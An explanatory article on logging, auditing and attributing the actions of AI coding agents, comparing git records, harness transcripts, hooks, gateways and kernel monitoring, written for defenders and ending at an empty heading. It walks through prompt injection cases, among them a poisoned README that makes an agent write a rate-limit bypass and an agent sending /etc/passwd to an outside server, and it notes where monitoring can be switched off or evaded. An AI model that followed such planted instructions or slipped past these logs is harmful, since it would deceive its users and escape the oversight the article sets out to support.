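# Logging, auditing and attributing the actions of AI agents in shared codebases

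## What does an AI agent do when it changes shared code?

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task by repeatedly reading files, editing them, running commands and using the results to try something else. Code completion, an older form of AI assistance, suggests the next few lines while a person types. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent, by contrast, can take a task from the first description of a problem to a finished proposal with little human input.

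A shared codebase is usually a repository, a folder of files and their full history. Most teams track that history with git, a version-control program, and store the shared copy on a hosting service such as GitHub. People and agents take a copy, change it, save the change as a commit (a snapshot of the files with a short description) and propose the commit for the main branch, the version everyone builds on. When something breaks later, somebody has to work out who made which change.

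### One task, from issue to merge

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, use an invented but very ordinary example. Both work at JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and releasing software, and their paper proposes a record format of their own. In the example, a team has an issue, meaning an entry in its task tracker, that asks for a limit on how many requests a client may send to the address where orders come in. A developer, whose login is ada@myorg.com, opens the coding tool Cursor and types a prompt: limit the rate, check the guidelines first, then add a "token bucket". (A token bucket gives each client a supply of tokens that refills at a steady pace, and every request spends one.)

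Two pieces of software now share the work. The model, here Claude Opus 4.8, takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file on its own. The harness, Cursor, is the program around the model. It sends the model Ada's prompt, a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer wrote in advance) and a description of the available tools. The model's output can contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model produces a final reply.

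The harness can also cause problems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this layer "scaffolding" and gives the example of an agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding did not pass on all the error messages from the terminal.

In Ada's task, the agent reads the guidelines and gets a list of the program's existing routes from an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that uses it to offer tools such as a database query or a search of the company's tickets. The agent then writes a new file, `rate_limit.py`. An agent would normally then run the project's tests, read the failures and edit again, perhaps several times, and the final file does not show the abandoned attempts.

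A session is one run or conversation, from first prompt to last action. Ada's change took three sessions and a little under twenty minutes. A harness can also start sub-agents, which each handle part of a job, such as searching the codebase while the main agent plans. Each sub-agent has its own session, so Kainan and Hershman's format has a field for the parent session. More than one model may also be responsible for a change. On 28 October 2026, GitHub launched Copilot Fusion, which picks a model or a mix of models for each step of a task, according to Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026).

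Once the tests pass, Ada or the agent commits the change and pushes it, which uploads the commit to the hosting service. One of them then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commit into the main branch, which colleagues can read and discuss on its own page. The push also starts automated tests, security scans and checks that the new code fits with the rest, as Kumari describes in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. GitHub says, according to the article, that one push can generate thousands of further reads by these systems. Developers call this automatic building and testing continuous integration.

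A person then reviews the change by reading the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and either approves it or asks for revisions. A team can protect its main branch so that the hosting service blocks the merge until a reviewer has approved it or a required test has passed. The reviewer usually sees the diff and the description, but not the session that produced them.

Kainan and Hershman think this breaks the old assumption that a reviewer can always ask the colleague who wrote a change why they made it, because an agent's session ends and leaves nobody to question. That seems a little too strong, since Ada can still explain what she asked for. But she may have been working on something else while the agent ran, and she probably can't say from memory which files it read or which commands it tried.

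### Whose account the agent uses

An agent's harness on a developer's laptop normally runs under the developer's own login. Unless someone restricts it, the agent can reach the developer's files, git settings, and stored passwords and keys. Its commits carry the developer's name, and its pushes reach GitHub with the developer's credentials. In one case cited by Ezell and colleagues, an agent with remote-login access to a user's machine changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

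A cloud agent runs on a server, usually in a temporary machine that is deleted after the task, and often has its own account. Horikawa and colleagues identified commits by GitHub's Copilot agent and Cursor's cloud agent from the author accounts `Copilot` and `cursoragent`. For Anthropic's Claude Code, they had to rely on a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Users can change or remove this line.

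A separate account makes it easy to see that an agent acted, but it does not identify the person who assigned the task. A name like `Copilot` is shared across many customers' sessions, so someone still has to find the right session and person in another record.

Agents running on a laptop are also getting harder to distinguish from agents running in the cloud. Cursor is both the editor on Ada's laptop and a cloud agent with its own account. Constantin reports that GitHub now lets a single cloud session move between its Copilot app, the VS Code editor, the command line and the web. A developer can therefore no longer tell from the interface alone where an agent runs or whose credentials it holds.

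### What git stores about a commit

Git keeps rather little about each commit, and most of it comes from whoever, or whatever, runs the commit command.

| Field | What it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A reference to the state of all files | Git computes it from the files |
| Parent | The identifier of the previous commit (two or more for a merge) | Git takes it from the history |
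| Author | Name, email address and time for whoever wrote the change | Local settings, or text typed into the command |
| Committer | Name, email address and time for whoever created the commit | Local settings |
| Message | Free text, including any trailers | A person or an agent writes it |
| Signature (optional) | A cryptographic seal over the commit's contents | Whoever can use the signing key |

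The author and committer are often the same. They differ when, for instance, a maintainer applies a patch somebody else sent in. The sender stays the author, and the maintainer becomes the committer.

The author field of a git commit is plain text. Anyone who can run commands, including an agent, can put any name and email address there with a single option on the commit command, and git does not check whether that person exists or agreed. GitHub matches the address to a user account and shows that user's profile beside the commit, which can make a false name look convincing. The hosting service can identify the account that pushed the commit because a push needs credentials, but it records this in its own logs, not in the commit.

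A signature is better evidence because it shows that someone with access to a particular private key signed the commit's exact contents. But if Ada's key is unlocked on her laptop, commits the agent makes there can carry her valid signature, just like commits she makes by hand.

Git also computes each commit's identifier from its contents, including the identifier of its parent. If someone alters an old commit, its identifier changes, and so does that of every commit built on it. This makes it hard to change history unnoticed, but it doesn't reveal whether an author name was false when the commit was created.

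### How much code agents write

Git has no field to record that an agent wrote a change, so every figure for agent-written code depends on how the person reporting it counts. The best-known figure comes from Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), who wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* on 22 April that AI generates 75% of all new code at Google, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve it. The figure was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

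Pichai did not say how Google measures the 75% of code that is AI-generated, including whether it counts lines, commits or something else, or how it counts model output that an engineer half rewrites. Right after giving the figure, he wrote that Google is "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", which suggests that a fair part of the 75% came from simpler tools such as code completion. The share that agents wrote could be a good deal smaller.

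Anthropic gave an even higher figure in a filing for its stock-market listing, stating that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing does not define "contribution", and Anthropic warns in it that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high figure because it sells Claude.

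The Russian technology company Yandex does specify its unit, putting AI's share of new lines of code at 90% for November 2026, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* (2026). The figure is still hard to compare with Anthropic's, because a long generated test file adds hundreds of lines but might count as one contribution.

Surveys measure something different again. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites this alongside Google's figure and concludes that nobody has measured the industry-wide share, which seems right.

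The broadest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly report on activity on its platform. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The report excludes spam, GitHub's own staff and bots it can identify, and compares agent-drafted pull requests with those in which GitHub detected no agent, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). Some of the comparison group may well contain agent work that GitHub missed. The count also doesn't show how much people rewrote the drafts before merging them.

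All of these companies report on themselves, and most of them sell AI coding tools. Independent counts can be far lower, partly because they depend on visible labels. Horikawa and colleagues found recognisable agent signatures on 5.9% of commits in their sample of established open-source projects, and treat that as a lower bound. Even so, the upward trend is hard to doubt. Kumari reports that GitHub's total number of commits, which does not depend on anyone deciding what counts as AI-written, reached 7.38 billion in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier. People now have much more code to review, or to decide not to review.

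### Logging, auditing and attribution

Logging, auditing and attribution are separate jobs, though people often treat them as one. Logging records Ada's prompt, the file the agent read, the call to the MCP server, the file it wrote and the time of each step.

Auditing checks that record against what was allowed, so it requires a rule as well as a log. For example, a company might permit only certain models, forbid agents to edit the payment code, or require a human to review every change.

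Attribution establishes who or what caused a result. Suppose the new limit is ten times too strict and the service starts rejecting real customers. The log shows that the agent wrote the number. But the issue may have contained the wrong number, the guidelines may have been out of date, the model may have misread them, or Ada may have edited the file by hand afterwards. Every step could have followed the rules, in which case the audit would find no violation and the cause would still be unknown.

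An incident may also have more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain that can include how developers built the agent, the circumstances it worked in (its task, its tools and the information it encountered), and its own errors in understanding or deciding. Prompt injection attacks show why this chain matters. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a code comment, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an email with hidden instructions let security researchers extract sensitive user data through Microsoft 365 Copilot.

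If the same thing happened in Ada's session, the commit could carry her name even though the agent wrote the code and a stranger intended the change.

Two kinds of software that companies already use to detect intruders are relevant to agents. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects and correlates logs from many systems, such as login services, firewalls and cloud accounts, and raises an alert when events match a rule or depart from the usual pattern. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on an individual laptop or server and watches which programs start, which files change and which network connections open. It can alert security staff or act directly, for example by stopping a program or cutting the machine off from the network. On Ada's laptop, EDR software would typically record that Cursor started a command line and that the command line ran the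 tests, all under Ada's login.

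## What must a session log contain for an audit?

Someone auditing Ada's rate limit would want to know things that EDR software doesn't record, such as what she asked for, what the agent read before it wrote `rate_limit.py` and whether anyone approved its commands. Keeping everything is expensive, though. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions that cloud agents ran on GitHub, holds 28.5 million tool calls, or about 46 for each session with a non-empty log. So it makes sense to start with the auditor's questions and work out which fields are needed to answer each one.

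| Question | Fields needed | What stays unknown without them |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the session? | Person, account, machine, session identifier, parent session | Whether a person or another agent set the task |
| What instructions did the agent have? | System prompt, rule files, every user prompt | Whether Ada asked for the behaviour |
| What did it read? | The location of each source and the text the model received | Whether a file or web page held hidden instructions |
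| What did it do? | Each tool call with its full arguments and time | Which command or edit caused the damage |
| What came back? | Results, error messages, success or failure | Whether news of a failed test reached the model |
| Which software ran? | Requested and actual model, harness version, settings, tool versions | Whether an update caused the fault, and which other sessions share it |
| What could it do? | Credentials, permission settings, policy version, refused calls | Whether the agent broke a rule or the rule allowed the action |
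| Who approved it? | Approver, time, and what the approver saw | Whether a person agreed or a setting let the call through |
| Which change resulted? | Commit identifier and final status | Which session to open when a commit turns out to be faulty |

### What went into the model

Ada's prompt may be a tiny part of the text the model receives. Besides the system prompt, the harness may add rule files (standing instructions for agents that a team keeps in the repository) and any number of other files, web pages and search results.

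Ezell and colleagues propose an activity log that covers all of these inputs, along with the model's reasoning traces, replies and actions. The log would also cover other parts of the harness, such as filters, because a filter can change what the model receives. Each entry would include a time, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and a label for the component. Entries for tool calls would also record the tool's state before and after the call and how the agent got access, for example with the user's credentials or through an account it created.

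Ezell and colleagues' analysis of the Microsoft 365 Copilot attack shows why so much detail might matter. It's unclear from public accounts whether the model mistook an instruction hidden in an email for the user's, or recognised that it came from someone else and followed it anyway. Ezell and colleagues think investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces, plus the change history of Copilot's defences. They concede that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its output.

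Some harnesses can already record most of the model's input, but they record much less by default. According to Anthropic, Claude Code leaves prompt text, tool arguments and tool content out of its exported traces unless someone turns on three separate settings. Recording the complete system prompt requires another tracing mode, which is still in beta. With all of these on, Claude Code still cuts long values at 60 KB by default, so the trace could miss a hidden instruction near the end of a long file. The trace records the original length, so an auditor can see that something is missing. The trace also omits the output of tool calls that fail with an error. Panther, a security-monitoring company, describes another setting that writes the full request and response of every model call to files, which is probably the closest an administrator can get to the complete input.

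### Actions, results and versions

The command a harness runs can differ from the one the model proposed, for instance because a person edited it before approving it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed log format, therefore has separate fields for the proposed action and the exact command that ran. It also records the outcome from what the tool returned, not from the agent's account. This seems right, since an agent's closing message that all tests pass is only a claim, which has to be checked against the test program's output.

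The format leaves out the model's reasoning on the grounds that it varies between providers, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be covered by contracts that forbid logging it. This directly contradicts Ezell and colleagues.

For an audit, a record of what an agent read is as important as a record of what it wrote. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding assistant that adds payments to a web application, overlooks an existing route and plans a duplicate. An auditor can't tell from the finished code whether the agent ever opened the file containing that route. Better instructions on searching the codebase might fix the problem if the agent never opened the file. If it did, the model failed to take in information it already had.

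An auditor also needs two model names, because a developer usually picks a general name and the provider serves a particular version. In Ada's session, the requested model is `claude-opus-4-8` and the resolved model, the version that answered, is `claude-opus-4-8-20260701`. Real records are often less complete. *AgentLogs* has no model for 25.3% of its sessions, and it identifies the agent from the account that ran the job because the task record didn't name it. If a harness can switch models between steps, as GitHub's Copilot Fusion can, one model name per session isn't enough.

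Version numbers can also mislead if somebody alters a tool without changing its number. To detect such changes, *Agent Flight Recorder* stores hashes of the agent program, its tools and any add-on packages it loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the content changes. Ezell and colleagues add the random seed and temperature (a setting for how much the model's output varies), which investigators need to rerun the session. A rerun can still go differently, so it can't replace the log.

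### Permissions and approvals

*Agent Flight Recorder* stores the policy version with each verdict (allow, deny or escalate to a person), so that auditors can judge each action by the rules in force at the time. If Ada's company banned agents from editing its payment code on 1 May, an auditor with only the current policy would wrongly flag an edit made on 30 April.

The log should also record refused calls. If an agent tried six times to read the production password and failed each time, the commit would look normal, but the security team would still want to know about the attempts. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, includes a status for every action and a fixed reason code for every denial.

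*OpenPort Protocol* has separate fields for the user whose identity an action ran under and the person who approved it. On Ada's laptop, both may be Ada. She may have approved a command by reading it and clicking a button, or by telling the harness last month to allow all such commands. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists a Claude Code event that distinguishes automatic approval from a user's approval. Claude Code's traces also record how long each call waited for a decision, according to Anthropic. If Ada approved a forty-line script after half a second, she probably didn't read it.

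The log should also identify the credential used for each call. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that links a tool call to its session, the agent's plan at that moment and a capability token, which is a credential that permits only certain actions. If a token were stolen, investigators could search for every call that used it.

Logging is harder when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of delegation as it stood at the time of the call, because the last token doesn't show how the authority was passed down. It also warns that links between records take the most resources to store and search. For a coding team, the essential link is the one to the parent session. Without it, a reader can easily mistake the prompt that started a sub-agent for something a person typed.

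### The session log in "Agentic process evidence"

The session log that Kainan and Hershman specify requires only a session identifier, the harness's name and version, and a timeline of one or more events, each with an identifier, a type and a time. The requested model, the resolved model, the agent's name, the parent session and the resulting commit are optional.

A log can meet the specification without naming a model, although Kainan and Hershman ask for a log "as complete as the harness can make it". A loose format is easier for harness makers to adopt, but a company that wants to audit its agents would have to require more of the fields in its own policy. The specification lists no field for the system prompt, the permission settings or the approval of a tool call, but the harness may add extra fields to an event.

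Their filled-in log of Ada's first session covers about a minute and contains nine events. A finished tool call should have two events that share an identifier. The first records the arguments before the call, and the second records the result or a hash of the changed file afterwards. The agent's request for the list of routes has both events. Its request to read the development guidelines has only the first, which gives the file's path. An auditor could see that the agent asked for the guidelines, but not what they contained, and couldn't be certain that the read succeeded.

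A separate signed statement about the whole commit also names the guideline files, with a hash for each, along with an accountable owner, any human reviewers and the ticket. However, the statement points to a copy of the guidelines in the company's file store, while the log points to a copy on Ada's laptop, and nothing in the example shows that the two were identical. If someone had tampered with the laptop copy, the signed statement would still cite the clean one.

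The example also contains two inconsistencies that can be spotted because the log's fields are exact. The session took place on 8 April 2026, but the resolved model's name ends in what looks like a later date, 1 July 2026. And the hash for the finished `rate_limit.py` is the well-known SHA-256 hash of an empty file, although the agent reported that it had added the rate limiting. Both values are presumably placeholders, because Kainan and Hershman offer the logs as illustrations and don't report on the system in operation, but in a real log either inconsistency would be a good reason to investigate.

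### One poisoned file and three kinds of log

Imagine that Ada's agent also read the README of a package the project had downloaded, and that an attacker had hidden an instruction in it for coding agents to let any request with a certain header skip the rate limit. The agent wrote this exception into `rate_limit.py`, and Ada committed it. When a colleague finds the exception two weeks later, an update has replaced the README, and git has no old copy because teams usually keep downloaded packages out of the repository. The investigator has to work out whether Ada asked for the exception, the model came up with it, or the agent got it from a file.

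What an investigator can establish depends on what the company stored. Three companies have published their choices, all describing their own products. Coder, which sells software for managing development environments, passes model traffic through a gateway, and its *Audit AI sessions* lists what it keeps. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company used hooks to log Cursor on its own developers' machines. WorkOS, which sells login and audit-log services, built plug-ins for four coding agents and explains their limits in *One audit trail for every coding agent, and what it proves* (2026).

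| Content | Coder | Elastic | WorkOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Last user prompt | Left out | Hash and short preview |
| Reasoning | Kept when available | Left out | No field listed |
| Tool arguments | Kept | Command line, file path and tool name | Hash, with a preview of commands |
| Tool results | Discarded | Status and duration only | Hash |
| Reply text | Discarded | Left out | No field listed |

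With Coder's log, the investigator could reconstruct much of what happened. The prompt shows that Ada asked for a rate limit and no exception. The tool calls show the agent opening the README and later writing a file containing the exception. The reasoning, if the provider returned any, might mention the README's instruction. But the README's text is missing, so the investigator couldn't rule out that it was harmless and the model misread it.

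Coder says it discards tool results because they can be very large and "generally have lower audit value than requests", though it plans to support storing them. That judgment of their value seems wrong for prompt injection, because the attack arrives in the result of a read. Coder discards replies because text alone can't affect outside systems, but a reply can affect Ada. If the agent told her that the exception was a standard testing feature, that would help explain why she committed it.

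The source of a logged prompt can also be uncertain, because Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, insert system instructions into messages labelled as the user's. Coder's gateway keeps the last message in a block of these, but Coder says it can't be certain whether a person or an agent sent a request.

Elastic's log would identify Ada's machine, the session and the model, and show that Cursor read the README and then edited `rate_limit.py`. It would contain no prompt or file contents, so it couldn't rule out any of the three explanations. Elastic accepts that the log would reveal an attacker's influence only through the agent's actions, and argues that actions are what an incident responder needs. That argument is stronger for other attacks. If the README had told the agent to upload a password file, the log would contain the whole upload command. But Ada's task called for editing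 `rate_limit.py`, so the edit doesn't look suspicious.

Elastic attributes the missing prompts and reasoning to the hooks that vendors provide. But Cursor lists hooks for the prompt, the reply and the agent's thoughts, at least for its cloud agents, so leaving them out looks more like a choice. Elastic's script also keeps each hook's original data in a field called `raw`, so how much content the log omits must depend partly on what Cursor includes in that data.

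Unlike the other two logs, WorkOS's hashes could confirm the exact text the agent received. If the investigator obtains the old package version, they can hash its README and compare the result with the stored hash of the tool result. A match would show that the agent received exactly that text, including the hidden line, assuming the laptop reported honestly. Similarly, if Ada handed over her copy of the prompt, the stored hash could confirm that she hadn't changed it.

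The hash check only works for text the investigator already has. If the attacker withdrew the poisoned version and nobody kept a copy, the investigator can't recover it from the hash. A single changed character also breaks the match, so the check fails if the harness added line numbers to the README before the plug-in computed the hash. A short preview of Ada's prompt may stop before the sentence that matters.

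A gateway such as Coder's could fill part of the gap in its logs by keeping a hash of each tool result it discards. This would take little storage, because a SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file.

### What full logs expose

A log that stores everything can expose secrets and personal data. Elastic found that agents constantly read `.env` files, where projects keep connection settings and often passwords. A log with full tool results would repeatedly copy those passwords into another system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log, with its personal data and details of access tokens, itself becomes a valuable target.

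Employees also object to the loss of privacy. Elastic describes even its metadata as a detailed record of how individual engineers work. If the log included full prompts, a manager could also read the questions Ada was too embarrassed to ask a colleague.

Redaction removes the sensitive parts of a log before storage. *OpenPort Protocol* keeps secrets out of its audit events and lists the fields it redacted, so an auditor can tell a removed value from an empty one. But automatic redaction can miss unusual secrets, and it can remove evidence. If an agent leaked a password, the team has to know which one to replace, and the redacted log doesn't show that. Consistent labels such as "password 1" and "password 2" would solve this, but someone then has to protect the list that matches labels to passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting only the copy that goes into an incident report and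 keeping the full log for investigators who ask for it. This preserves the evidence, but the full log is still a valuable target for attackers.

Besides the weaknesses in Ada's case, hashing protects short or predictable text poorly, because anyone with the log can hash every four-digit code or common password and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this by also requiring a secret key, but an outside auditor then needs the key to check a match.

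Elastic uses field-level access controls to hide the agent fields from its general security roles, and gives full access to the small team that runs the system. Auditors can still get all the stored evidence, but it may take longer. An analyst who notices strange traffic from Ada's laptop at night has to reach someone on that team to check whether an agent caused it. Access rules also give little protection if a team member misuses the data or a thief takes the whole store.

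Before the rollout, Elastic also told its staff what it would collect, who could search it and why. It reports no pushback on the basic idea, but it could promise that nobody was reading code or conversations. A company that stores prompts can't make that promise, and its staff may well react differently. Telling staff what is recorded can also reduce the audit's coverage, because they can then avoid being recorded. For example, the hooks that Elastic distributes through its company account don't capture sessions run under a personal Cursor login.

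*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also mentions differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. This could work for a dashboard of how much each department uses agents, but not for auditing a session, because the auditor needs to know exactly what one person's agent did.

A company could also delete the sensitive log later. Kainan and Hershman point out that their signed statement survives if a company deletes or amends a log for privacy reasons. The statement would still list the owner, the tools and usually the model, but no one could use its hash of the deleted log to find out what the README contained.

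Splitting the log is probably better for most teams. Metadata and hashes can go into the system that security staff search every day, while full prompts and tool results go into an encrypted store that two people must agree to open. Everyday searches would then expose fairly little, and an investigator could still read the README, but the split would require extra storage and add some delay.

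## Where can agent activity be recorded, and what does each place miss?

Ada's company could record her session in five places: the harness's own files, hooks in the agent's loop, the connection to the model and its tools, the laptop's operating system, and GitHub.

### The harness's transcript and telemetry

A transcript is the harness's record of a session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each session's transcript as one file under `~/.claude/projects`, with a separate entry for each part of a model's reply.

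But Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. The colleague who found the exception in `rate_limit.py` after two weeks could probably still read Ada's transcript, but after two months it would be gone. A company can set a longer period for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their transcript formats can change, so an update could break a program that reads them. The transcript is also stored in Ada's own account, so she or her agent could edit it.

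The transcript also records only what passes through the harness. If the agent runs `npm test`, the transcript can show the command and its printed output, but not which files the test program opened or which servers it contacted.

Claude Code and Codex can also send records to a company server while the session runs, so the company keeps a copy after the transcript is gone. Both use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting monitoring data, and the export is off by default. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists Codex events for each prompt, approval decision and tool result, but the prompt event contains only the prompt's length unless someone turns on recording of the text.

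Claude Code's exported records give the source of an automatic approval as "config" whether it came from company policy, a rule Ada saved last month or the harness treating the tool as harmless. An auditor can't tell from that label who made the decision. The records include Ada's email address if she signed in with a Claude account. If she used an API key, they identify only the installation and the session, and the company has to add her name itself.

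Administrators can lock the address that receives Claude Code's records, but unless they also lock the setting that turns the export on, a developer can still switch it off. A settings file in the repository can also switch it off for people who enabled it only in their personal settings, so anyone who gets a change to that file merged could stop the export for some of their colleagues. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a repository.

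A company that uses several harnesses would like to search all their records in the same way. OpenTelemetry is developing common field names for this, but they keep changing. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans (timed records of single operations) for agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines them for calls to a model. Both had the status "Development" in April 2026. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search saved under the old name would miss records that use the new one. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. As of August 2026, the conventions had their own repository but were still in development, according to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure.

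Claude Code doesn't fill in OpenTelemetry's standard fields for token counts (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes). Its own input count leaves out text the provider had cached, while the OpenTelemetry count includes it. Anyone who compares the two directly will underestimate how much text Claude Code sent. For now, a company with several harnesses has to translate some fields itself.

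### Hooks and Elastic's deployment

A hook is a point in the agent's loop where the harness runs an outside program. Before Ada's agent runs a command, Cursor can start a company script, pass it a description of the command and wait for the script's permission to continue. The script can also write a log in a format the company chooses.

Elastic did this for Cursor with a script of about 280 lines. The script extracts fields such as the command, file path and MCP server from each event and writes them as a line in a log file. A monitoring program already on Elastic's machines sends the lines to a central database. Elastic uses the hooks that wait for permission because they carry the most detail, but its script always replies "allow". It does so before trying to write the log, so that a full disk or a bug can't hold up a developer.

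Elastic tested the script on one laptop for about six weeks and rolled it out in May. In the first two months it collected over 13 million tool-call events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. Almost a fifth came from Cursor's command-line version. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, though Elastic's staff had expected agents to spend most of their time running commands.

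Elastic also found more than 300 different MCP servers in the log, 86% of them used by only one or two people. It had previously listed only the servers people remembered to mention. Each server can give an outside party access to a developer's session, so this may be the most useful finding for the security team.

Elastic's title refers to "13 million tool calls", but there were almost certainly fewer calls than events, because a single shell command can trigger one hook before it runs, another afterwards and a third that covers any successful tool call. The four-to-one ratio may also depend on which events Elastic counted.

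The deployment has several limits, most of which Elastic states openly:

- It fails open, meaning that if the script crashes, the agent's action goes ahead and the log has a gap. Cursor can block the action instead, but Elastic didn't want to interrupt its developers.
- A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script. Developers can also edit the local log file before the monitoring program sends it.
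- It records neither prompts nor the model's reasoning.

To find gaps, Elastic looks for machines that stay active while their agent events stop. It also recommends keeping a separate inventory of where Cursor is installed. During Elastic's own rollout, the deployment tools reported success on every machine, but no records arrived because Cursor loads its hook settings only at startup. Elastic had to prompt people to restart the program.

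Hooks can also miss details depending on how an agent performs an action. Elastic checks the file-path field to find agents that opened `.pem` files, which often hold private keys, but that field is empty in its sample record of a shell command. If Ada's agent ran `cat server.pem` instead of using Cursor's file-reading tool, the search would miss it, although the filename would still appear in the command field. If the agent ran a script that opened the key, even the filename might not appear in the log.

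Codex's hooks have larger gaps. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of May 2026 they caught only simple shell calls and didn't cover web searches, so they wouldn't record a search that led Codex to a poisoned page. Codex also runs matching hooks at the same time and lets a hook rewrite a command, so a logging hook may record a version that never ran.

Codex users can disable their own hooks but not those their administrators manage. Codex also skips any new or changed hook until the user approves it, unless the hook is in the managed settings. A team that distributes a logging hook through its repository could therefore lose records each time the hook's definition changes, until every user approves the new version.

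### A gateway on model and tool traffic

A gateway is a server between the harness and the model provider. A company can configure Codex to send model requests to the company's own gateway. The log is then on a machine that Ada and her agent don't control.

A gateway can capture the whole Claude Code conversation so far, including the system prompt and earlier tool results, because each request contains it. The text of the poisoned README would therefore pass through Coder's gateway, but Coder discards it. Coder groups requests into sessions using a key that the harness supplies. Claude Code and Codex send this key automatically, but other harnesses may not, which makes their requests harder to group.

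A gateway records that the model requested a command, but not what happened on the laptop. Ada may have refused the command or edited it before it ran. The next request normally contains the result as the harness reported it, but there may be no next request if Ada closes the session. The gateway also misses any programs the command started, unless their output goes back to the model.

A gateway can also miss tool traffic. A company can route requests to remote MCP servers through it, but an MCP server running on Ada's laptop can exchange messages with the harness without using the network. Coder adds a firewall that counts a session's network requests, including blocked ones, and reports the domain the session contacted most. If a session didn't go through the firewall, Coder shows "Disabled" instead of "No activity", so an auditor can tell missing data from a session that made no requests.

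OpenAI uses a network proxy for Codex inside the company (OpenAI, 2026). The proxy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex can export these decisions with its other logs.

Ada could avoid a gateway by changing the address back or using a personal account. A company can make this harder by blocking direct connections to model providers on its network, or by issuing credentials that work only through the gateway. Neither measure helps if she uses her own laptop at home.

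### The operating system

The operating system handles every program start, file access and network connection on the laptop, so monitoring it can capture what `npm test` did after the agent started it. But the agent and Ada share an account, so according to Elastic, EDR software can't tell their actions apart. Even a record that Cursor started the shell doesn't show which of them ran a command, since Ada can also type commands into a terminal inside Cursor.

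Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *AgentSight* to connect this activity to the conversation with the model. It uses eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One set of probes watches the encryption library that a harness uses and copies prompts and replies in unencrypted form. Another set reports new processes, opened files and network connections from the kernel.

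AgentSight links the two streams in three ways:

- It builds a tree of all the processes the agent started, including those started by other programs in the tree, and ignores processes outside it.
- It looks for actions within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply.
- It searches for text from the reply, such as a filename or web address, in the details of later actions.

A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for signs of an attack or a fault.

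Zheng and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they claim that these signals "definitively establish causal relationships". If Ada takes five seconds to approve a command, the command falls outside the time window. AgentSight can still place it in the agent's process tree and look for matching text, but if two replies are similar, it may be unclear which one led to the command.

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight. With monitoring, exploring a repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a repository 0.4% longer, an average of 2.9%. The code-writing task slowed by about a second and the compilation by a third of a second, so three runs give a fairly rough estimate. Still, the slowdown seems small enough for everyday use.

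The AgentSight paper also presents three case studies. In one, an agent had to download and build a project whose README sent it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. In another, the second model identified a loop in which an agent kept repeating a web search with the same invalid arguments. In the last, AgentSight showed that six agents working on one codebase were losing time to locked files and to waiting for each other.

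These cases show that the method can work, but not how reliably, because Zheng and colleagues tested only one prompt injection attack and don't report how often AgentSight raises false alarms during normal work.

The AgentSight paper also describes the kernel and network boundaries as tamper-proof. An ordinary program can't easily avoid the kernel, but someone with administrator rights can stop the monitoring. AgentSight was built for Linux, so it wouldn't cover the Macs and Windows machines in a fleet like Elastic's. Monitoring on Ada's laptop also can't record what a cloud agent does on a provider's server, or what a remote MCP server does after it receives a request.

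A company can instead link the two kinds of record later. When endpoint software at OpenAI raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent looks up the original request, approvals and tool results in Codex's logs, then passes its analysis to the security team.

### The code-hosting platform

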